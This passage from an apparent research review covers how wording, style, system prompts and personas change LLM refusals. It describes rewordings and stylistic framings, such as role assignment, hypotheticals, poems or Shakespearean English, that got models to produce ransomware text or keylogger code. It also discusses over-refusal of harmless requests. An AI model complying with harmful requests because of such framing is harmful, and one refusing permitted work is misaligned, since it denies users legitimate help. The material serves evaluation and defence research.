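To test whether wording alone can flip a model between refusing and complying, a researcher writes several variants of each base request that all ask for the same thing. The topic, task, level of detail, form of the output and any stated purpose have to stay fixed, and it helps to write these down first. Vocabulary, word order, formality and grammatical form (a question or a statement) can vary.

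Rewording a request can change what it asks for more easily than the writer expects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models give up an answer when the user objects, using five paraphrases of each kind of objection. Models appeared to abandon their answer 0.9% of the time after one paraphrase and 25% to 30% of the time after three others. Those three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider, and models responded to the objection itself. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, they replied that they had no friends. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments were replies of this kind. The researchers kept the paraphrases, which they had fixed in advance, but added a second round of labelling to separate these replies from real abandonments.

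Software can catch some of this drift beforehand. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They run it in both directions and keep the lower probability:

meaning score = min( P(original entails variant), P(variant entails original) )

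Shortening "How do I kill a Python process?" to "How do I kill a process?" loses a detail, and only the check from the variant back to the original would detect the loss. A second test compares how predictable the two texts are to a language model and rejects variants that are much less natural than the original. Otherwise, a model might fail on a variant only because its wording is clumsy.

A person still needs to read the rewordings that pass these checks. One of Chen and Besenk's printed examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the pair scores 0.65. Another review, with "superb" replaced by "good", scores 0.74 against the original, so a cut-off of 0.6 would accept both changes.

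Even a careful paraphrase can change how often one model refuses and barely affect another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a prefix about a lawyer to 200 requests set in a criminal-law context, then reworded the prefix. Llama refused 11 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, while refusals by Apertus, an open Swiss model, rose from 34 to 57 after the rewording. A single paraphrase cannot show whether Apertus is sensitive to wording in general or reacted to an alarming phrase in this one, so researchers need many variants and a way to score them together.

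### Refusal boundary entropy

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, scores a neighbourhood by how mixed its outcomes are. The score, called refusal boundary entropy, is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over refusals, partial answers and full answers.

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of variants with outcome i, and an outcome that never occurs adds nothing. Suppose 25 variants of a request produce 20 refusals, 2 partial answers and 3 full answers. The shares are 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12, so

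H = 0.80 × 0.322 + 0.08 × 3.644 + 0.12 × 3.059 = 0.92 bits

The minimum is 0, when all variants have the same outcome, and the maximum is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The table gives other cases with 25 variants.

| Refusals | Partial answers | Full answers | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.92 |
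| 9 | 8 | 8 | 1.58 |

Entropy does not show whether a model mostly refuses or mostly complies. A request that the model refuses 20 times out of 25 scores the same as one that it answers 20 times. Entropy also does not measure how fully the model complies. If two of the five full answers to the first request become partial, the score rises from 0.72 to 0.92, although the model has complied less. The refusal rate and the share of each label should therefore be reported alongside entropy.

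Calculating one entropy from the pooled variants of many requests mixes differences between requests with sensitivity to wording. If a model refuses every variant of half the requests and answers every variant of the rest, each neighbourhood (the variants of one request) has an entropy of 0, but the pooled replies have an entropy of 1 bit. To measure sensitivity to wording, a researcher has to calculate the entropy of each neighbourhood and then average. This average still includes sampling noise, which the researcher could detect by running the unchanged request 25 times as a control.

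### What flipped in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Heverin collected 65 base prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. They asked for harmful material such as malware, code for a keylogger (software that records what someone types) or text for ransomware. Heverin reworded each prompt 25 times and labelled the 3,274 replies by hand. A reply counted as a flip if it partly or fully answered the request.

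| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Variants with a partial answer | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Variants with a full answer | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Base prompts with at least one flip | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Pooled entropy | 0.293 bits | 0.346 bits |
| Flips on ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Flips on keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Flips on malware code | 0% | 0% |
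| Flips on other or mixed outputs | 4.4% | 5.1% |

Flips were concentrated in 18 of GPT-4o's base prompts and 21 of GPT-4.1's, more than a quarter of the total for each model. These prompts averaged about four flips each out of 25 chances, while most base prompts never flipped. If flips had been spread evenly over all variants at the observed rates, about 67% of GPT-4o's base prompts and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have flipped at least once, more than double the actual shares.

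This concentration means that some requests are much closer to the boundary than others, but it does not show that rewording pushed them over it. A prompt with a 16% chance of being answered under every wording, including the original, would also flip about four times in 25 runs. Heverin did not run the unchanged prompts 25 times, so the study cannot separate the effect of rewording from chance.

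Heverin concludes that the type of output requested predicts flips better than the phrasing does. The link between outcome and type of rewording was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Heverin does not give the number of base prompts for each type of output, and the ransomware rates exactly match what a single base prompt would produce with four flips in 25 on GPT-4o and six in 25 on GPT-4.1. Heverin's regression allowed for replies to the same base prompt being related, but if an output type has only one base prompt, this correction cannot separate the effect of the type from the effect of the prompt. The zero for malware code has the same weakness if that category contains few base prompts.

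There is also a problem with what the variants asked for. Heverin used five kinds of rewording:

- assigning the model a role, such as analyst
- placing the request in a hypothetical
- changing the scope or level of detail
- adding limits, such as asking for a non-operational description
- asking for something more conceptual

The last three change the request itself. A model that refuses to write a working keylogger but explains in general terms what keyloggers do arguably responds correctly, yet the study counts this as a failure of refusal. A fair test would use only the first two kinds, but Heverin does not report base-prompt flip rates for those alone. OpenAI has also replaced both models several times, so the figures are more useful for planning a test than for judging current assistants.

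### ParaGuard and the consistency of false refusals

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked at requests that models ought to answer. They sampled 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar benchmarks and generated five variants of each, for example by changing the formality or softening an alarming keyword. Each variant had to pass three filters:

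- **Same intent:** a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 between the variant and the original, after a small model had turned each into a vector.
- **Real rewording:** an overlap in characters of no more than 0.90.
- **Harmlessness:** a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70 from three classifiers.

The resulting set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts. For each prompt that a model refuses, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that it answered and compare the refused prompt with each of them:

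confusion score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average distance between the vectors for the two prompts' tokens, taken in order. Probability shift is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable each prompt is to the model overall, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average over its five neighbours. Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, which the paper treats as severe. Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

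| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, so a benchmark that reports only refusal rates would show almost no difference between them. By the paper's measure, 204 of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, but only two of Qwen's were. Anonto and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen's boundary between refusing and complying is far more stable.

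The hundredfold gap depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.75. Mistral's average index is just below that value and Qwen's is about two standard deviations below it, so a difference of 0.067 between the averages produces a huge difference in the share of scores above the cut-off. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.70 would give about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen, which is still a clear difference but only about fourfold.

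It is also doubtful that the index measures inconsistency. Two identical prompts would have a confusion score of 0 even if the model refused one and answered the other, which would be a clear inconsistency. Moving a clause to the start of a sentence raises token drift because the tokens no longer line up, even though the meaning is the same. A high index may therefore mean that the refused prompt is unlike the answered ones, which could be a good reason to treat it differently. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the dataset, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

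The clusters are loose. A similarity of 0.60 may show that two sentences share a topic, but not that they make the same request. Questions about killing a process and restarting it, for example, share a topic but ask for different things. The harmlessness filter keeps prompts in the middle of the risk scale, which selects for borderline wording but doesn't show that an answer would be safe. The labels come from phrase matching, and Mistral and Qwen may phrase their refusals differently, so even their near-identical refusal rates are uncertain.

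A safety classifier can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on several paraphrases of a stock refusal. "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" had an average safety score of 0.96 out of 1, but for at least one user prompt its score differed from the original refusal's by 0.98.

Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals of risky-looking paraphrases are more consistent than its refusals of safe ones, with Confusion Rates of about 28% and 60%, but their breakdown does not support this. Among close paraphrases with little overlap in characters, the rate was 27.8% for high-risk prompts (five of 18 refusals) and 27.3% for low-risk prompts (three of 11). There are too few refusals to establish much either way.

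A simpler measure would count the clusters that contain both refusals and answers. Suppose two models each refuse 5% of 5,000 prompts, arranged in 1,000 clusters of five. One refuses every prompt in 50 clusters and none elsewhere, so it is perfectly consistent. The other refuses one prompt in each of 250 clusters, so a quarter of its clusters are mixed. Average cluster entropy also distinguishes the models, at 0 bits for the first and 0.18 bits for the second. Neither measure needs token vectors or a cut-off, but both depend on good paraphrases and reliable labels.

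### Requests for a list, a poem or old-fashioned English

When a paraphrase does change whether a model refuses, only a few words may be responsible. *DDOR* (2026) finds them with delta debugging, a technique from software testing. It splits a refused prompt into blocks, removes one block at a time and tests what is left. If the model still refuses, the block stays out, and the search continues with smaller blocks. For the Python question, this might leave little more than the word "kill". But when *DDOR* placed a single fragment in new harmless prompts, the fragment often failed to cause refusals reliably, so the surrounding words matter too.

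Other phrases make models more likely to answer. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, splits requests into a style pattern and a core. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the style pattern is "create a list of" and the core is "healthy snacks". The researchers took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, had GPT-4o reduce each to its core, and gave both versions to 36 models. Of these, 32 complied more often with the full requests. The increase was largest in Mistral's models and small or negative in the Llama and Gemma models. The effect had no significant relation to a model's size or release date.

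However, cutting a request to its core removes some of its content as well as its style. "Healthy snacks" does not ask for anything in particular, so a model might reply with a definition or a question. If the topic were harmful, a judge could count such a reply as safe, which would make the full request look more effective than it is. In one printed example, the cut also removed a demand for detailed instructions.

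A smaller experiment avoided this by adding six styles to 50 hand-prepared harmful requests. Asking for a list, the study's best-known example, had the smallest effect, raising the harmful-compliance rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The average increase was 3.5 points for code, 5.1 for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. Asking for a poem or a news story instead of a set of instructions also changes the requested output, so those results don't measure the effect of style alone. Shakespearean English comes closest to a pure change of style, and it raised the rate in 31 of the 36 models.

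Xiao and colleagues suspect that models learn these associations from harmless training examples. If nearly every request for a list in the training data gets a helpful reply, a model may become more likely to answer any request phrased that way. Supporting this explanation, the style patterns that increased compliance in the OLMo models appeared more often in OLMo's training data. Models that gave more attention to the style words than to the core of the request also tended to show larger increases in compliance (rank correlation 0.456), although this does not establish that attention caused the increases.

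Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples in one style and then tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Compliance with the harmful requests rose most when their style matched the training examples. After training on lists, the model also complied more often with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase. Mixing in harmless examples without the style reduced the effect.

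The remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples written in the same style as the fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, for test requests in the same style.

| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | SafeStyle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
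| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |

For lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well, but for the other three styles they only partly offset the damage. Another defence, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a reply, also kept harmful compliance nearly constant for poems (+0.6 points). However, the model benefited less from fine-tuning with this defence than with SafeStyle, as its win rate on poem requests rose by 12.2 points instead of 16.6.

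These win rates come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, so they would barely change if the model began refusing borderline requests. Training on fifty refusals of list requests might make a model more likely to refuse harmless list requests too. A developer who uses SafeStyle should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests in the same style, with questions like those in XSTest.

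### Asking for an explanation instead of something usable

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* deliberately changed the requested output. It started with prompts that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and each rewrite asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. In an invented example, "Write a sick note I can send to my employer" would become "Explain what a sick note usually contains".

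The models received each of 265 rewrites four times, and 263 of the rewrites never produced a response that both judges labeled a refusal. Counting every disagreement between the judges as a refusal lowers the number to 257.

Some borderline prompts would get four answers in a row by luck, so the paper estimated how many to expect if rewriting had no effect. If a model refused the original r times in four tries, and every refusal probability p was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it answers the next four times is

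E[(1 − p)⁴], where p follows a Beta(1 + r, 5 − r) distribution

This is 28% after one refusal, 12% after two and 4% after three. Over the whole set, the paper's expected number of rewrites without a refusal was about 29, compared with the 263 observed.

The result fits Heverin's claim that the type of output matters more than phrasing, and it is based on many more requests than Heverin's. It also gives a reason to doubt some of Heverin's flips, because the variants that asked for a more conceptual description also changed the type of output requested. But a language model wrote the rewrites, and it may have replaced alarming words as well as changing the requested output. The paper did not test paraphrases that kept the requested output the same, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from wording.

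Four versions of each request would separate the effect of wording from the effect of the requested output: the original, a paraphrase that asks for the same output, a request for an explanation that keeps the original's alarming words, and a paraphrase of that request. Comparing versions that ask for the same output would measure the effect of wording, and comparing versions with similar wording would measure the effect of the output. If alarming words matter mainly when the user wants something usable, paraphrasing will make a large difference for the original request and a small one for the explanation request.

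## Separating a greater readiness to refuse from better judgement

A developer can change how often a model refuses the same requests by adding a safety instruction to the system prompt. If the model then refuses harmful requests more often, it may still be no better at telling them from harmless ones, because it may also refuse harmless requests more often.

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a jury. Instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones. A stricter system prompt could affect a model in the same way.

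### Hits, false alarms and the two formulas

The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Unsafe requests produce more evidence on average than safe ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold can sort every request correctly. The question about killing a Python process, for example, may produce more evidence than some unsafe requests.

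A hit is the refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm is the refusal of a safe one. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d', is the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the two groups. It is 0 for a model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

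In the invented example below, a stricter prompt raises correct refusals from 95% to 98% but also false refusals from 10% to 19%. The last column shows an improvement in judgement for comparison.

| | Original prompt | Stricter prompt | Better judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refusals (H) | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| False refusals (F) | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| z(H) | 1.645 | 2.054 | 2.054 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.878 | −1.282 |
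| d' | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.34 |
| c | −0.18 | −0.59 | −0.39 |

The stricter prompt lowers c by 0.41 and leaves d' at 2.93, roughly as if it added the same amount to the margin of every request, safe or unsafe.

Simpler scores can mislead here. Subtracting false refusals from correct refusals gives 85 points for the original prompt and 79 for the stricter one, which looks like worse judgement, while correct refusals alone suggest better judgement. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that both measures, like the overall percentage of correct decisions, depend on the criterion as well as on discriminability.

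A stricter prompt may still be the right choice. Suppose a service receives 10,000 borderline requests, of which 500 are unsafe. The stricter prompt reduces harmful answers from 25 to 10 and increases false refusals from 950 to 1,805. That is 57 extra false refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 57 times as bad as a false refusal. Under the theory's assumptions, the best criterion is

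best c = (1/d') × ln[ (safe requests × cost of a false refusal) / (unsafe requests × cost of a harmful answer) ]

If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, the best c is −0.57, very close to that of the stricter prompt. If it is only 20 times as bad, the best c is −0.02, and even the original prompt is too strict. The developer has to choose this ratio, because it can't be measured from the model.

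Telling a model how common unsafe requests are might also move its criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on a different judgement, whether an AI wrote a given text, by raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. Leaving out comparisons where the model gave nearly every text the same answer, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 that remained, while d' shifted reliably in only three.

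### Eight families of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the two formulas to refusals by 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts and kept the users' requests fixed. The prompts covered eight families, each with a different priority, at three levels of clarity, with three wordings for each combination. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit one states when it applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback adds an instruction for uncertain cases.

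Ten open models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A judge model sorted the replies into six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help (a limited or alternative answer), hierarchy preservation (following a higher-ranking instruction) and source isolation (treating quoted text as material rather than instructions). For d' and c, only replies in the refusal category counted as refusals. The analysis of response types also included 2,520 items from IHEval, a test of conflicting instructions.

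Six of the families each targeted one response type, and the table shows how often each type occurred under its matching family and under the other seven.

| Family | Priority in the system prompt | Intended response type | Under other families | Under this family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Answer directly when safe | Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuse | Decline harmful requests | Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
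| Clarify | Ask when the intent is unclear | Clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe Help | Offer a safe version of the task | Safe help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hierarchy | Put system instructions above the user's | Hierarchy preservation | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Source Isolation | Treat outside text as data | Source isolation | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Evidence | Answer only with enough information | none | – | – |
| Transform | Analyse harmful text without obeying it | none | – | – |

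Every prompt family made its intended response more common, but none produced that response in most cases. Even under the Refuse prompts, the models refused only about a fifth of all items, many of which called for an answer.

The prompts changed the criterion more than discriminability. All 13 models were readier to refuse under Refuse prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under Answer prompts, where it averaged 0.553. For a model with the study's average d' of about 2.37, this difference in c corresponds to a rise in correct refusals from 74% to 81% and in false refusals from 4.1% to 6.9%.

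More detailed prompts also made models more ready to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. However, the three levels differ in more than clarity. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", but fallback prompts in seven of the eight families do. In the Answer family, for instance, the vague prompt is a plain request to be helpful, while the fallback prompt includes instructions to refuse clearly harmful requests. The models may have responded to the mention of refusal rather than to the extra clarity.

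Gupta and Tanwisuth measure the size of each effect by partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. This leaves out the variation due to the other factors, and because the models differed so much, it makes the prompts look more important than they were overall. The table therefore also gives each factor's share of all the variation, calculated from the study's published F statistics.

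| Factor | Criterion: partial eta squared | Criterion: share of all variation | d': partial eta squared | d': share of all variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.942 | 90.9% | 0.914 | 90.7% |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 2.2% | 0.080 | 0.7% |
| Clarity | 0.188 | 1.3% | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | – | 5.6% | – | 8.5% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. On the same requests, Gemma 4 31B had a d' of 3.02 and a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama 70B had a d' of 0.98. No rewording of the system prompt in this study raised d' by nearly that much. If both models refused 5% of safe requests, the formulas imply that Gemma would refuse about 92% of unsafe ones and the DeepSeek model about 25%.

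Prompt family had a small but statistically significant effect on d'. Answer prompts had an average d' of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for Evidence prompts. With the criterion at its average, switching from Evidence to Answer prompts would raise correct refusals from about 75% to 79% and lower false refusals from 5.9% to 4.8%. Most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied between models. The analysis counts such model-specific effects as unexplained variation, so a particular prompt could still improve a particular model's judgement.

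An instruction to be careful in a system prompt is therefore best treated as a way to set the model's criterion for refusing. It needs testing on both safe and unsafe requests, because correct and false refusals are likely to rise together. If the model makes too many errors of both kinds, changing the model is more promising than adding warnings. Telling the model to ask clarifying questions may also help with ambiguous requests, where refusing and answering can both be mistakes.

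### How far these numbers can be trusted

Because of the cost, the refusal analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. The set that all 13 models shared had 20 safe requests and eight unsafe ones. With three wordings of each prompt, there were 24 replies to unsafe requests for each combination of family and clarity.

A single reply can then change the result considerably. Since z(100%) is infinite, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. A model that refuses all 24 times, and never refuses a safe request, gets a d' of 4.45 and a c of 0.17. If it refuses 23 times, d' falls to 3.95 and c rises to 0.42. This change in c is as large as the average difference between the Refuse and Answer families.

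The main finding does not depend on these three models. For the ten open models alone, the partial eta squared of prompt family was 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for d'. The published d' values, such as 4.08 for Gemini and 2.88 for Opus, are too uncertain to rank the frontier models. They are also not comparable with values from the full set of requests.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test. It was given only the reply, so it could not check whether the reply suited the request. One human rater labelled 105 replies, all from the frontier models, and agreed with the automated label on 68.6%. Most of the disagreement concerned safe help: the judge gave the same label to only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater put in this category. d' and c depend only on whether a reply counts as a refusal, and the published breakdown implies that the rater and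 the judge agreed on this for at least 91 of the 105 replies. The results for d' and c are therefore more reliable than those for the six response types, although nobody checked the labels for the open models.

Counting safe help as a non-refusal can also understate how well a model detects harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to hurt someone and offers a crisis line instead has correctly identified the request as harmful, but the reply counts as a miss. A prompt that makes such replies more common can therefore lower both the hit rate and d' without making the model less safe.

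The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among safe requests as among unsafe ones. If it does not, d' changes with the criterion even when the model's judgement stays the same. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe requests, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for unsafe ones. With the threshold at 1.5, H is 84.1%, F is 6.7% and d' is 2.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises H to 93.3% and F to 22.7%, and d' falls to 2.25. Answer prompts had the highest criterion and a slightly higher d' than Evidence prompts, so that difference in d' could be an artefact of unequal variation.

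Researchers can test the equal-variance assumption with graded ratings but not, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, with refuse-or-answer labels. For a language model, they could estimate each request's refusal probability from repeated samples and calculate H and F at several cut-offs. If the variances are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a better example for reporting results in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached an empty white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests and tested 17 models that accept images, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The image clearly moved the criterion in 17 settings, making models readier to refuse in ten and less ready in seven. They calculated a confidence interval for each estimate by resampling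 the requests, and a second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of replies.

In that study, d' showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the image raised correct refusals from 90.1% to 96.8% and false refusals from 40.0% to 74.1%, which lowered d' from about 1.54 to 1.21. Developers should therefore measure d' after each change to the input instead of assuming that only the criterion has moved.

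The criterion, c, depends on the test set because it is measured relative to the midpoint between that set's safe and unsafe requests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models should take an action, warns against comparing c across benchmarks for this reason. A c of −0.2 on one benchmark and 0.3 on another does not show that the model was readier to refuse on the first. A fair comparison of two system prompts uses the same requests for both.

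### System prompts for biology research

RefusalBench, the set of protein-design tasks from Weidener and colleagues, shows how much the effect of a system prompt can vary between models. In a side experiment from May 2026, they gave five models 36 of its prompts, 12 from each of the three risk tiers, under four alternative system-prompt conditions. One condition had no system prompt. Another described the model as a researcher who uses professional judgement, a third described the user as a qualified researcher, and the last instructed the model to refuse when in doubt. Each model answered each prompt five times per condition, giving 180 replies per model in each condition.

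| System prompt | Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Nova Pro (Amazon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral assistant (main study) | 97.2% | 80.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| None | 94.4% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Researcher using judgement | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Vouching for the user | 100.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
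| Refuse when in doubt | 100.0% | 80.6% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 86.7% |
| Range over the four alternatives (points) | 5.6 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 26.7 | 86.7 |

The two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 points, but this is not evidence of steadier judgement. Most of their refusals came from a content filter outside the models. Both models also refused every prompt in the two higher risk tiers under every condition, so any change had to come from the benign third of the prompts. Opus 4.7 already refused between 83.3% and 100% of those, which left little room for a stricter instruction to raise the rate.

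Adding a sentence that vouched for the user seemed to backfire, as Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. The printed confidence intervals overlap (30.1–54.3% and 49.0–72.9%), although Weidener and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping. The 60 replies in each cell also come from only 12 prompts, so the whole difference could come from two or three prompts changing from always answered to always refused. The result doesn't prove that such a sentence does harm, but it is a reason to test one before relying on it.

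Nova Pro refused 86.7% of the time when instructed to refuse if in doubt, which is 156 refusals in 180 replies. Only 120 of the 180 replies were to prompts in the higher tiers, so at least 36 of the 60 replies to benign prompts must have been refusals. The instruction therefore caused a false refusal rate of at least 60% in a model that had refused almost nothing before. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused so much less that nearly all their refusals could have been in the highest tier. The published tables break the results down by tier only for the Anthropic models, so they do not show whether the instruction made Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refuse the right prompts.

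The figures for the three other models also depend on how refusal is defined. One of the judge models labelled many long, substantive answers "non-responsive", a category that the main study counts as refusal. When that category is included, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts without a system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt. When it is excluded, the rates are 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction is associated with more refusals instead of fewer. Weidener and colleagues report results under the narrower definition and disclose the change.

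In their main study, they score models by Youden's J, the refusal rate on the highest tier minus the rate on the benign tier. J is more informative than a single refusal rate. Grok 4.20, for example, had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. However, J can fall without any change in d', as the same subtraction did in the worked example, from 85 to 79 points. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it detected dangerous prompts no better. That could mean worse judgement, or a lower criterion in a model that already refused nearly all the dangerous prompts.

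A system prompt that worked on one model may do nothing on another, or make it nearly unusable. A developer who writes "when in doubt, refuse" needs to test that instruction on the exact model and service they will use, with harmless requests from their own field. If a separate filter produces the refusals, rewriting the prompt may not help, and the developer may need a different access arrangement or provider.

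### Personas and false refusals

Many system prompts describe the user or ask the model to adopt a persona. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested whether mentioning a persona causes false refusals. They combined 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, with 16 open models, three tasks and nine wordings. A typical question was whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. Testing every combination on every text was impractical, so they drew ten random pairings of persona and wording for each text.

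Refusal rates varied widely between tasks and even more between models. On average, models refused 14.68% of questions about offensiveness, 5.64% of those about politeness and 1.37% of those about whether one sentence follows from another. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of questions and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. The two Llama 2 models account for about 70% of all refusals on this task, and without them the average would be 5.1%.

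Personas increased refusals in most models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen 1.5 32B never refused without a persona but refused 17.27% of the time with one, and Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rose by 14.08 percentage points. Rates also differed between personas, averaging 14.67% for a Black person, 12.34% for a white person and 4.24% for an able-bodied person across the politeness and offensiveness tasks. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the model as the strongest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

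This order agrees with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that the model matters most, but the study behind it used only safe requests. It therefore gives a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, and calculating d' or c requires both. A persona may have made a model readier to refuse in general, or worse at recognising that a question about offensive language is harmless. The researchers also put the persona in the task question rather than in a system prompt, and none of the studies in this section tests whether the same words have the same effect in both places. They detected refusals by phrase matching, and the models they tested are now old.

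A developer whose system prompt mentions a user's race, religion, gender or disability should still run the same requests without that detail and with other groups substituted. If the model refuses more often for some groups, the simplest remedy is to remove the detail, unless the task needs it. If the task does need it, the developer should also test revised prompts on unsafe requests, to see whether a revision has corrected the unequal treatment or only made the model less likely to refuse requests for every group.

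## Checking the chat template in training and in use

Software adds control tokens around the request and the system prompt, so a researcher can keep both fixed and still send the model a different input. Most people who test a model never see those tokens. If one is missing, the conversation on the screen looks the same, but the model may refuse more or less often.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted 3,130 distinct chat templates in GGUF files in April 2026. The GGUF format packs a model and its template into one file, and Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million such files in about 180,000 repositories. Many of the differences between templates are legitimate, because the files contain many different models. But third parties make most of the files by compressing a developer's original release, so two downloads of nominally the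 same model may have different templates. Anyone comparing their refusal rates should compare the templates first.

### How the input drifts from the training format

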